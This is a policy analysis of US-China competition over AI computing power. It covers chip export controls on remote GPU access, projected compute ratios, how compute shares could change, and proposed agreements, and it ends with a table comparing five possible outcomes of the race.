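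In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau released a rule meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. They also need one to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

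The Fortune commentary objects that the rule covers the chips but not their rental. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access, but the Senate has not passed it.

Small changes in policy can have large effects. Astral Codex Ten cites the Institute for Progress's projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 with no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the United States also allowed large chip sales to China, its advantage could fall to about two to one. Under the square-root rule, that fall from ten to one would reduce the American advantage in research speed from 3.2 times to 1.4 times.

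One objection to blocking chip exports is that it makes China build its own chip industry sooner. Astral Codex Ten answers that China wants to be self-sufficient anyway and would use American chips while it developed its own. This is persuasive for the next few years, when China has no substitute, but less so for the 2030s, because a government that cannot import chips has more reason to pay for expensive domestic ones.

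### Whether influence afterwards depends on share of compute

If one country ends the race by force, it decides who may have chips, so computing power that its rivals acquire late helps them only as much as the winner allows. If several countries stay independent, each one's influence may depend on how much AI it can run, so computing power that arrives late could still matter.

ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a flagship product, but not in large numbers. Similarly, China can train a competitive model with a fraction of America's compute, but it would struggle to serve as many customers. Most of this difference would not show up in a benchmark score.

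A country's share of the world's compute can change quickly because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If a country has 10 percent of the total, the total grows 2.5-fold a year, and the country gets half of all new chips for two years, its share rises to about 44 percent. This is the strongest argument that late compute still matters, because being behind in 2028 would hardly affect the country's share in 2035. But the country would still need factories or suppliers to provide those chips, and the leader would have to allow it to catch up.

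A country's share of compute would matter less if the important differences came from how people used AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered, but that China concentrates on other races, such as efficiency and adoption. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute could still benefit greatly if it used that compute in its factories while the rival put much more into research or low-value uses. If AI did nearly all work, though, a shortage of compute would be a shortage of workers, and efficiency could make up for only part of it.

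### Whether an agreement fixes shares

Governments could stop late compute from changing the result by agreeing on what each side may do with it. A cap on training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would not be enough, because whoever had the most chips when the cap ended would start with an advantage. A limit on each country's share of the world's compute would remove that problem but would be harder to negotiate.

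Countries would bargain based on their expected future shares as well as their current ones. China would have little reason to accept a permanent 10 percent share if it expected to have 30 percent by 2035. The United States would have more reason to sign early, while its share was still high. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty over a similar problem.

Larsen and Dean's proposal limits how companies use compute instead of how much they own. Companies would report how they used their compute, and an independent auditor would check the reports. In the proposal's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable. Under the square-root rule, cutting that share to 15 percent would make its research about half as fast.

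The same rule shows how much the United States could cut its research compute on its own. If a Chinese laboratory spent 64 percent of its compute on research and an American one had 3.5 times as much compute in total, the American laboratory could cut its share to about 18 percent and still keep pace. At 15 percent it would run at about nine tenths of the Chinese speed, and its lead would slowly shrink. The calculation ignores the help the American laboratory would get from its better AI. It also assumes that China does not pool its laboratories' chips. If China did, even a much looser cap on the American share would be risky.

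If the United States slowed down alone, China might slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, calls for any American slowdown to be matched by Chinese restraint. If China depends on copying as much as Anthropic says, the United States would lose less by slowing down first than that condition implies. But an American slowdown would still give China more time to stop depending on American AI as its own computing power grows.

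### The outcomes compared

The table compares the five possible outcomes of the race on these conditions. The last row shows how much late compute matters in each case.

| | One country wins by force | One country outgrows the rest | Several powers check each other | Governments stop or slow AI | Competition continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding point | When the leader can disarm its rivals | Gradual, over a decade or more | Whenever one power pulls ahead | When the limit ends | None |
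| If software alone speeds up AI | The win may come before rivals' chips | The leader gets a head start, but factories still take years | A bid for dominance is harder to see | Limits on chips work less well | This outcome is less likely to last |
| If the leader blocks rivals' chips | It gains time to prepare | Its growth lead is easier to keep | Rivals have more reason for sabotage | Rivals have less reason to sign | Leads last longer |
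| Influence from share of compute afterwards | Little, because the winner controls the chips | Large, because AI workers produce the output | Large | Large when development restarts | Large, unless adoption matters more |
| If an agreement fixes shares | Only the winner can enforce it | The gap may stop growing | The balance is steadier | The agreement decides the result while it lasts | Rivals compete on use and efficiency |
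| Importance of late compute | Almost none after the win | High early, low once the gap is very large | High | Low during the limit, high after it | High |
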